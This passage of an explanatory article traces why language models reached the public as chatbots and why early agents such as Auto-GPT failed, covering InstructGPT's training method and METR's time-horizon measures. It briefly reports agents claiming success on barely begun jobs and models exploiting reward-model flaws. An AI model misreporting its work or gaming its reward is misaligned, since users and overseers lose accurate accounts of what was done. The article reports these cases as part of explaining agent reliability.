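# Why AI companies stayed with chatbots, and how this affected the pace of AI progress

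## What does it mean for AI companies to stay with chatbots?

A chatbot is a general-purpose AI assistant that answers one message at a time and then waits for the user's next message. From late 2022 to about 2025, most companies that built large language models offered them to the public as chatbots. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Many people had instead expected agents, in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input between steps, or systems not based on language models.

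AI companies have partly moved on from chatbots. As of December 2026, the leading companies are focused mainly on agents, while most individual users still mainly chat. Shivam's *AI in 2026*, a review of the year for an Indian business newspaper, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta among the companies that expanded into agents. In *The twilight of the chatbots*, Ethan Mollick (2026) wrote that working through a job with a chatbot, one request at a time, was still common and useful, but that people increasingly did their valuable work another way. Whether the companies have left chatbots behind depends a good deal on what counts as a chatbot, so some basic terms need defining.

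### From text prediction to conversation

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers first train it only to predict text, using a very large collection of books, articles, code and web pages. The result is called a base model. Predicting text well requires considerable skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and breaks off at the start of a worked solution. To continue that page correctly, a model needs some working procedure for long multiplication.

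A base model continues documents rather than answering people. If someone types that they want to spend four days in Lisbon in May, it might continue the text like a travel forum post, adding that the writer has never been to Portugal and is worried about hotel prices. The old solution was to format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's part. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 version that put fourteen sample conversations, each with a helpful Assistant, before the user's question. This produced a rudimentary assistant without further training.

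Companies now rely mainly on post-training, which covers all training after text prediction, including training on human preferences and on tasks with checkable results. OpenAI (2022) described how it post-trained ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. It also converted the data from InstructGPT, an earlier model for following single instructions, into dialogue and mixed it in. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and trained ChatGPT to produce replies with high scores. The trainers only ranked individual replies, and no part of the procedure scored whether the user's task got done.

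For the Lisbon trip, the chatbot suggests a neighbourhood, explains how to compare fares and drafts a plan for each day. If the user writes that the Thursday flight is full, it proposes Wednesday. But the user still has to open the airline's website, type in the passport number and pay.

### The same trip with an agent

An agent does the searching and the form-filling too. To do so it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, an environment and a loop to act in. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Carried over to travel, it would go like this:

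1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a web browser and the user's calendar.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance a search for flights to Lisbon.
3. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.
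4. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user. The message may report that the trip is booked, or ask for permission to pay.

One pass through this loop can take hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in a single query, so the harness also has to keep the prompt within that limit. Once the record of the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

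The harness and the model are separate. According to Bolin, Codex can run on any model whose provider supports the right programming interface. Mollick points out that a good harness adds to the model's existing ability. A company could therefore use the same model in both a chatbot and an agent.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who complain that AI companies stayed with chatbots may have any of three claims in mind:

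- The product is a chat window. The user types, the system replies, and nothing happens until the user types again.
- Developers train the model to be a conversational assistant, a helpful character who responds to a user.
- The architecture, meaning the design of the model itself, is a text-predicting transformer. The transformer is a type of neural network that interprets each piece of a text by weighing its relation to the other pieces.

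A system can have some of these features without the others. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes ELIZA, a therapist program from the 1960s that held conversations using simple pattern-matching, not a language model. A base model uses a transformer but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant.

Codex shows that a company can give up the chat window and still build its product as a conversation. Codex's main output is often changed files on someone's computer, and the user may see little of the work as it happens. But each item in the opening prompt has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", and each run ends with an assistant message reporting, for example, that the file the user asked for is now there. Bolin counts the whole run, including all its tool calls, as one turn of a conversation. By that definition, an agent that spends an hour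 on the Lisbon trip would be spending the hour on a single reply.

Any argument about progress depends heavily on which claim is at issue. If the chat window was the only thing holding models back, a better harness should quickly and cheaply bring out abilities they already have. If years of training on single replies left models poor at long tasks, they need different post-training, which takes longer. If the transformer is the obstacle, no product decision will help, and the field would need new research, which would take an uncertain amount of time.

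### From ChatGPT to personal agents

The main steps away from the plain chat window came late and then close together.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview. For the next two years the chatbots improve a great deal, but by 2024 people on AI forums are asking where the agents are.
- April 2025: OpenAI launches the command-line version of Codex, which works on code on the user's own machine.
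- July 2025: OpenAI adds an agent to ChatGPT. It merges Operator, which could use websites, with Deep Research, which could write up findings from many sources, and it works in a virtual computer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*.
- October 2025: Codex leaves its preview stage, as the programmer Simon Willison noted while live-blogging OpenAI's developer event.
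- May and June 2026: Google announces Gemini Intelligence, which can order food or book rides across a phone's apps. Apple introduces a new Siri that can also act across apps.
- July 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, which can stay with an office project for hours. Reuters (2026) described it as an agent inside OpenAI's popular chatbot.
- 8 September 2026: Meta launches Muse, a personal agent with a free tier.
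- 29 September 2026: OpenAI introduces dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computer and browser. A dot can keep operating after the chat ends, Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, reported.
- 2 December 2026: OpenAI opens dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan.

The chat window is now mainly where people give instructions. Muse "exists in a chat interface", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) likens talking to it to messaging another person, but Muse also keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when it needs approval for a purchase. Users can reach a dot in ChatGPT or Slack, by phone call and, on some plans, by text message, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. These products still look like chat, but they no longer do nothing until the next message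 arrives, which was the defining habit of a chatbot. Free ChatGPT users do not have dots yet. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported that OpenAI had no date for bringing them to free accounts, and roughly nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users do not pay, going by the totals in RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

Assistant training has changed much less. Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that developers post-train models on dialogues between a user and an Assistant, and that users of the finished product mostly interact with that Assistant character. Anthropic, where all three work, says more broadly that most modern language models meet their users in this role. The researchers are unsure how complete their account of model behaviour is, but their doubt concerns what else may be going on inside the model,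 not the dialogue format, which is how they build the product. Agents use this format too, as the roles and closing messages in Codex show. The claim about assistant training therefore still holds in December 2026, though the assistant now also learns to use tools and finish tasks.

The architecture claim very probably holds as well, though there is less public evidence for it. In 2022 ChatGPT's name identified the architecture, since GPT stands for "Generative Pre-trained Transformer", as IANS's *OpenAI announces dialogue-based AI chat interface based on GPT-3 'ChatGPT'* explained. OpenAI's current models still carry the name, but a company can keep a name after changing the design, and neither Meta's launch post for Muse nor OpenAI's December post on dots describes the model's architecture. There is stronger evidence for the text-predicting half of the claim. Bolin describes the model taking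 in tokens, the small units into which software cuts text, and producing new ones in sequence, and Marks and colleagues describe next-text prediction as the first phase in training modern models. Some companies use rival designs, but the leading agents did not come from them.

### Was the chatbot a choice?

Ghosh and colleagues have made the fullest case that the industry could have developed differently. Their paper, presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026, uses "chatbot" to mean general-purpose conversational interfaces such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It excludes customer-service bots and specialist assistants that fit into an expert's existing way of working. They describe the chatbot paradigm as a "dominant sociotechnical configuration", which includes the interface and the investment, working habits and institutions that have grown up around it.

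Ghosh and colleagues note that AI long came in specialised forms that held no conversation, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and FourCastNet, which predicts the weather. They see the turn to chat after November 2022 as deliberate, and as one of the sharpest moves towards a single way of using computers in recent decades. In their view, companies valued general-purpose conversation over specialisation in particular domains, accountability and long-term social sustainability. The turn then reinforced itself, because as money and talent gathered around chatbots, the alternatives became harder to get. They also list interfaces that companies could still build more of, including sliders, simulations and visual editors, and note that Anthropic and Google already sell a few such products.

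These examples show that other kinds of AI product were possible, but they are weaker evidence that the choice of chatbots was "deliberate". Ghosh and colleagues do not reconstruct how any company decided. Their evidence fits a considered choice of values about as well as it fits a research preview that became unexpectedly popular and that competitors hurried to copy.

Their preferred alternative is tools that do a defined part of a job and leave the person to frame the problem and judge the result. For the Lisbon trip, that might be a fare map with adjustable dates. Such tools also differ from the agents that many people in the field were waiting for. An agent that takes over the whole booking is further from this ideal than a chatbot, so the industry's turn to agents in 2026 does not address their objection.

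Most of the paper concerns social harm: loss of skills, uniform answers, emotional dependence, lost jobs, and the electricity and water that data centres consume. Its appendix rates five classes of AI system against nine kinds of harm, and links only chatbots built on language models strongly to all nine. These ratings are judgements, and they do not measure any effect on the growth of AI capabilities. The remark about money and talent comes closest to addressing this. Concentrating both on chatbots could have slowed progress by taking them away from other designs, or sped it up by improving the language models that agents now run on.

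Two questions follow, and they need different kinds of evidence. The first is why companies with general-purpose language models offered them as chatbots for so long, when many people expected agents or other designs. The second is whether the years of concentration on chat slowed the growth of AI capabilities, sped it up, or made little difference.

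## Why did language models reach the public as chat assistants?

OpenAI tried to build agents six years before it released ChatGPT. In December 2016 it launched Universe, a platform on which an AI agent used a computer roughly as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's launch post, *Universe* (2016), described the goal as a single agent that could use its experience with some programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Most of the environments were small browser games, but in one of the more realistic tasks, the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it on a website. OpenAI used recorded copies of the sites, partly so that its agents would not book real flights.

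Part of the Lisbon trip was therefore already a research problem in 2016. The agents of the time were far from solving it in general, and the reason helps explain why chatbots came first.

### Agents without a language model

Universe agents learned mainly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely. Agents usually started with no knowledge. OpenAI described them as twitching randomly through tens of millions of trials until some twitches led to a reward.

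Learning by trial and error can work when rewards come often. In Pong, somebody scores every few seconds, and OpenAI's starter agent reached +17 out of a possible 21 after an hour of training. A flight search is much harder to learn this way because the agent gets no reward until the whole form is right, which researchers call a sparse reward. If the task takes six correct actions in a row, and a random click or keystroke is correct 1 time in 50, an agent acting at random would succeed about once in 16 billion attempts, and it would have nothing to learn from until the first success.

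OpenAI ran into the problem on some of its own browser tasks and got round it by training agents to imitate recordings of people. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues extended this approach in *World of Bits* (2017) by paying crowdworkers to write tasks as questions and demonstrate, with keyboard and mouse, how to answer them on real websites. Agents trained on these demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning could complete a range of the tasks. But the method still needed people to supply the demonstrations, and the agents had no general knowledge of what a departure date or a search button was for.

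Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, took the work on Universe as a sign of where the field was going. In *Issue 19* of a newsletter on AI, Clark (2016) suggested that the new strategic battleground was environments and computation, not static datasets. Computation did turn out to matter enormously, but the next big advance came from a static dataset, the text of the internet.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on both projects, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the web agents came "way too early" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He argued that rewards were so sparse that an agent pressing keys at random could use huge amounts of computation without making progress. The agent lacked the internal representations that a network acquires by predicting text, and today's computer-using agents work because developers build them on top of a language model. The blogger Zvi,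 in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that people had tried agents too soon, but added that focused effort can still take a premature approach much further than it would otherwise get, even if it eventually stalls.

Karpathy is judging with hindsight, but the account fits what OpenAI reported at the time. It doesn't explain why chatbots came before agents, though. GPT-3, a large base model, existed by 2020, and from then on a company could in principle have gone straight from a language model to an agent. The way researchers made base models useful helps explain why the first widely used products answered questions instead.

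### Prompting a helpful character

The method that took the fewest resources was the prompt of fourteen sample conversations. It came from Anthropic, where Askell, Bai and colleagues wanted a general assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Catherine Olsson are credited on both this paper and Universe, so some of the same people had moved from agents to assistants in five years.

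Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning. It ran to 4,600 words. None of the examples showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, apparently because that fitted the character. The prompt made small models worse at writing code. It made the larger ones, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and a rough measure of its size.)

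Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits because a prompted model only imitates. A model imitating helpful people might imply that it can book a flight when it can't. They therefore compared imitation with learning from rankings, in which a model learns which of two outputs is better. Ranking did much better than imitation where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but only slightly better where outputs either pass or fail, as with code run against tests. The quality of replies to people mostly comes in degrees, so this was encouraging for anyone building an assistant. It was less obviously useful for building an agent to do pass-or-fail tasks such as booking flights.

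### Training on human preferences

OpenAI turned rankings into a full training method for following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. The method, which OpenAI later reused for ChatGPT with small changes, had four steps:

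1. **Demonstrations.** GPT-3 learned to imitate labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers.
2. **Rankings.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine yields 36.
3. **Reward model.** The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings.
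4. **Optimisation.** Reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards high-scoring answers, using about 31,000 prompts.

The third step turns human taste into a number. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that this formula gives a high probability to the answers people preferred.

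In the fourth step the model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, producing text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise was roughly

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the model from step one gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that the earlier model would hardly ever have produced needs a much higher score to be worth it. The main version of InstructGPT also kept practising text prediction during this step, because without it the model got worse at some standard language tests.

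In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

New labellers who had produced no training data had similar preferences, which suggests that the original labellers weren't simply favouring what they had taught the model to do. The small model's advantage also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A fairly small amount of human feedback had taught it to answer a request instead of continuing the text, though it didn't necessarily know more than the large model. This was very valuable to a company whose customers found its expensive base model awkward to use.

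### Why the method suits single replies

In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each attempt consisted of one prompt and one reply, and the reward model scored the reply. This largely removed the problem that made the web agents fail, because every attempt earned a score, however poor the reply, and the model could already write sensible English when this training began.

Chat also keeps the human work manageable. A labeller can probably compare a few short answers in minutes. But if each attempt were an agent's week-long project, and labellers had to follow the work at the speed it happened, ranking four attempts for each of 33,000 tasks would take about 2,500 years of labour. Labellers could look only at the results, but then they would miss a reckless step that happened to turn out well. A single judgement on thousands of actions also gives very little information about which of them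 to encourage.

Labellers struggled to judge even short replies. When Askell and colleagues had contractors compare models in conversation, the contractors consistently preferred larger models up to 13 billion parameters, but showed little preference between the 13-billion and 52-billion models. The researchers attributed this to the contractors' limited training and incentive to finish quickly, rather than to the two models being equally good. Longer and more technical work would presumably have been even harder to judge.

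Training a model on human feedback requires outputs short enough for people to judge, but they don't have to be chat replies. In the data used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 8.4% of the prompts were chat, while 45.6% asked for a piece of text such as a story. The same method could have produced a range of writing and summarising tools, so it doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI made the whole product a conversation.

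### The conversation as a document

Adapting a language model to chat is a small technical step. A chat model receives a sequence of messages, each labelled with its speaker. For the Lisbon trip, the sequence would begin with the user's request for a plan for four days in May, followed by the assistant's draft itinerary and the user's reply that the Thursday flight is full. The sequence would end with the assistant's label, and the model would continue the text from there.

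The model still processes the conversation as one document, so without a way to stop, it might write the user's next line as well. In the version that Askell and colleagues built, the model ended each reply by producing the label for the human speaker, which signaled the software to give the user the next turn. Earlier messages stay in the document, so the user can write "make it cheaper" without explaining what "it" is.

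In a 2024 interview with Patel, John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave two reasons for preferring the chat format. The first came from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that answered questions using a web browser. People want to ask follow-up questions, and a model sometimes needs to ask what an ambiguous question means, so the team decided to make the next version conversational.

The second reason for choosing chat was technical and did not depend on whether users would pay for it. Schulman thought that "complete this text in a helpful way" was a badly defined task that confused both the model and the labellers producing its training data. Most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so with chat, labellers could agree more easily on what they were aiming for, and the model's behaviour became more consistent.

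### A low-key research preview

ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT mainly in its conversational training data and its public chat page. OpenAI's launch post illustrated the difference with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described Columbus as excited and enjoying the trip, while ChatGPT's first stated that he died in 1506 and then described a hypothetical visit.

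In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, noted in the same article that software developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, on their blog Planned Obsolescence, accordingly attributed the difference to presentation, user experience and marketing. This probably understates the effect of the training. Liam Fedus, whom Heaven also interviewed, said the conversational data had a big positive effect, and the Columbus answers differ in content as well as presentation. But Schulman also told Patel that adding a chat page to another of OpenAI's instruction models would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT.

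OpenAI nearly didn't release the chatbot. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and according to Schulman, people were so excited by early versions trained to follow instructions that they forgot about chat for a while. *Forbes* later reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that OpenAI's leaders shelved the chatbot that autumn to concentrate on products for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI tools. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told *Forbes* that nobody there had been especially keen on the chatbot.

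OpenAI employees had some reason to doubt that ChatGPT would be popular. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported that some OpenAI employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users within five days.

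Estimates of ChatGPT's early growth vary. Khaleej Times, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported more than 30 million users after two months, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cited estimates of 100 million in January. By either figure, it was among the fastest-growing software products ever. Leike admitted to MIT Technology Review that the team did not understand why it grew so quickly.

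Microsoft, which had a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, quickly began building the technology into Office and its search engine Bing, and Google soon released a competitor, Bard. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an extract from a magazine article on ChatGPT's third anniversary, credits it with making the chatbot the main way people use language models. Google already had the underlying idea and had published papers on two chatbots of its own, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman remembered these as mostly for fun, with the model playing a persona. OpenAI's success strengthened the case for offering a general assistant to the public.

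### A necessary stage or an accident?

One interpretation is that chat was a stage the field had to go through. Agents needed a language model, language models needed training to be usable, and the training that worked best in 2022 needed short outputs that people could judge. Several companies had also developed conversational assistants before ChatGPT showed that they would sell. Anthropic, for example, described training one with human feedback in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022). OpenAI's and Anthropic's work was not fully independent, since Amanda Askell was an author of both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2021 paper, but Google and Meta had chatbots too.

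The other explanation is that chat became the standard product by accident and stayed because it succeeded. OpenAI shelved its chatbot, then released it as a research preview and was astonished by the response. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the industry deliberately chose chat because of its values, at least at the company that started the trend. The analyst Benedict Evans suggested in July 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the speed of the success "might have been a trap". A chatbot looks like a finished product, so people could easily overlook how much dedicated software a language model still needed around it to be useful.

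The focus on chat also seems to have pushed aside web browsing, a tool that agents would later depend on. The ChatGPT prototype could browse the web, as WebGPT could, but the team played this down because the model already knew so much without it. Browsing added little to a good conversation, so it became optional.

Chance, though, mostly affected the timing and scale of the chatbot's arrival. OpenAI had briefly preferred specialised products, not agents, so the public would not have got agents in 2022 even if OpenAI had held the chatbot back. Another company would probably have released a general chatbot before long. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went ahead partly because he hoped to beat a competitor to market, according to Briefly's extract. The case for a necessary stage is strong for the language model and fairly strong for training on single replies. It is weaker for the chat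 window, which was a convenient place to use what that training produced. It is weakest as an explanation of why chat remained the main product for more than two years. That explanation works only if the models of 2023 could not yet work as agents, which programmers began testing within months of ChatGPT's launch by putting the models in a loop and giving them goals.

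## Why did early language-model agents fail, and what made later ones work?

The best known of these experiments was Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released as free software at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The user typed up to five goals, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to plan, act and look at the result until the model's output indicated that the goals were met. Within weeks it was among the most popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, but few people got finished work out of it. The model would repeat a search it had already run, lose track of its plan, or report success on a job it had barely begun.

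Auto-GPT already had a model, some tools and a loop, which are the basic parts of agents that work today.

### What passes through the loop

A language model produces only text, so an agent acts by writing text that a program, called the harness, can carry out. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short block of text that names the tool and fills in its fields. A call to a flight search, for example, might specify a trip from London to Lisbon, leaving on 14 May and returning on 17 May. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the conversation as a new message, labelled as coming from a tool, and the model continues from there.

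Suppose the model mistakenly puts 14 June in the first call. The search works and the prices look normal. The model then looks for a hotel in June too, because the conversation is now about a trip in June. Nothing in the loop checks the date against what the user wanted. A chatbot can make the same mistake, but its user would see "June" in the reply and correct it in the next message.

Auto-GPT ran its loop on GPT-4, which had no special training for it. The prompt required each answer to follow a fixed format containing reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and one command, but GPT-4 sometimes broke the format or wrote a command that didn't exist.

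Researchers soon measured how far such agents fell short. WebArena, released in July 2023, set 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The best GPT-4 agent in the original paper completed about 14% of them, while people completed 78%. In April 2024, OSWorld tested agents on ordinary desktop software, where the best one completed about 12% of tasks and people completed 72%. By September 2025, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 61% of tasks on a revised version of OSWorld. Companies now also test agents on the companies' own work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

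### Small errors over many steps

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, suggested that agents often struggled more with stringing many actions together than with the individual actions. If a task requires every step to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would therefore complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

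Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to 50%:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible job ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this argument to warn that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slow when the length of the jobs models can finish is growing fast.

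This arithmetic is also why a model could be an excellent chatbot and a hopeless agent. A chatbot user who gets 99 good replies out of 100 has little reason to complain.

### What the chat user was doing

In December 2024, someone on the online forum LessWrong asked, "Why don't we currently have AI agents?" Chatbots could already write code and explain how to do most office tasks, so it was puzzling that they couldn't do the tasks themselves. The most useful answer is that chat users silently correct the model's errors.

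A chatbot's user corrects its mistakes, but an agent has to work without that help. The user does this partly by objecting, as with the trip in June, but also by ignoring a bad suggestion, rewording a question the model misunderstood, or pasting in an error message after trying some code. These corrections don't feel like repair work, and people tend to credit the model with the final result.

A user's corrections can have a large effect. If a job takes 20 replies and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job without help about 36% of the time. If a user catches and fixes nine in ten errors, the rate of uncorrected errors drops from 5% to 0.5% per reply, and the same model completes the job about 90% of the time.

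Companies therefore had a technical reason to keep people in the conversation during 2023 and 2024. Experience with chatbots was also a poor guide to how close agents were to working, because it showed what the model and the user could do together.

### A half-life for agents

METR's main measure of agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR describes how it works this out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls, the fitted chance of completing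 a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, looked for a simple mechanism behind these curves. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed, an agent might have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success would then decay like a radioactive substance:

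S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon, or half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. To reach 80% reliability it has to stick to tasks about a third as long as its half-life, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. For 99% the fraction is about one seventieth.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He presented this as a rough regularity in a single set of tasks.

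Later models fit the prediction less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported those for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
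| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

In early 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A more flexible curve allows the hazard to rise or fall with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The fitted values of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which would put the 80% horizon at about 15% of the 50% horizon. The value for people was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks. Taken at face value, these results mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a job, perhaps because it notices and repairs mistakes.

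But the curve can't show that. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of its tasks and 15 minutes on the rest, with a constant hazard in both groups. Average success across the two groups falls to 80% at about 10 minutes and 50% at about 45 minutes, so the ratio is well below a third. At four hours the average is still 25%, whereas a single half-life of 45 minutes would give about 2.5%. The hazard seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier group. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

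METR's runs suggest that agents fail partly because errors compound and partly because they lack particular skills. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failing a task every time looks more like a missing skill than bad luck accumulating over many steps.

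Running the same task repeatedly gives a better test. If the hazard within each task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The equivalent task would be more than twice as long if the hazard fell during a task, and less than twice as long if it rose. When Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. Among the models with the longest horizons, the equivalent task was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests that failure becomes more likely as a job goes on. But this depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and difficulty may simply grow faster than human working time. In the newer of METR's two data releases, the result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people directly.

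### Do agents repair their mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* comes closer to answering this with a controlled experiment. The researchers gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so that it only had to carry out the steps. Its accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew. Part of the cause was what the paper calls self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when the preceding text contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger models did this too. One might expect this from a system that learned by continuing documents, since a document full of errors usually goes on to have more.

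Letting the model reason before each answer reduced the effect. Agents can also use feedback from their surroundings to fix errors, as when a coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. Ord's equation allows for such repairs, because it assumes only a constant rate of uncorrected errors. If an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps and fixes 90% of them, its rate of uncorrected errors is 0.1%, and the length of the job it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

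Recovering from mistakes therefore matters as much as avoiding them, and it is easier in kinds of work where mistakes are easy to notice. A bug in code often makes a test fail, but an agent that books a flight for the wrong month still gets a normal confirmation email.

### Too little data, memory and money

Early agents were also handicapped because their base models learned from what people had written, and people rarely write down each step of a task. The web has very few records of someone filling in an airline's form, choosing the wrong airport and going back. It has plenty of finished code, but far fewer records of the failed attempts that came before it. World of Bits had tried to fill this gap in 2017 by paying people for demonstrations.

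Early agents also had little working memory. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens at launch, or roughly 6,000 words, and one long web page could use up most of it. Auto-GPT stored notes in a database to get around this limit and retrieved those that seemed relevant, but when it retrieved the wrong ones, the model could easily redo finished work. Later models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

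Each pass through the loop also costs money, because the model has to process the conversation again. At GPT-4's launch price of 3 cents per thousand input tokens, a full prompt cost about 24 cents, so 50 steps with full prompts cost about $12, not counting output. If the agent succeeded one time in seven, as on WebArena, a successful 50-step job would have cost more than $80 on average, and someone would still have had to check which attempt had worked.

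### Training on results that a computer can check

The most important change was probably in post-training. ChatGPT's original training scored single replies by how much people liked them. In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, the developer gives the model a whole job and a program that tests the outcome. For a software bug it works roughly as follows:

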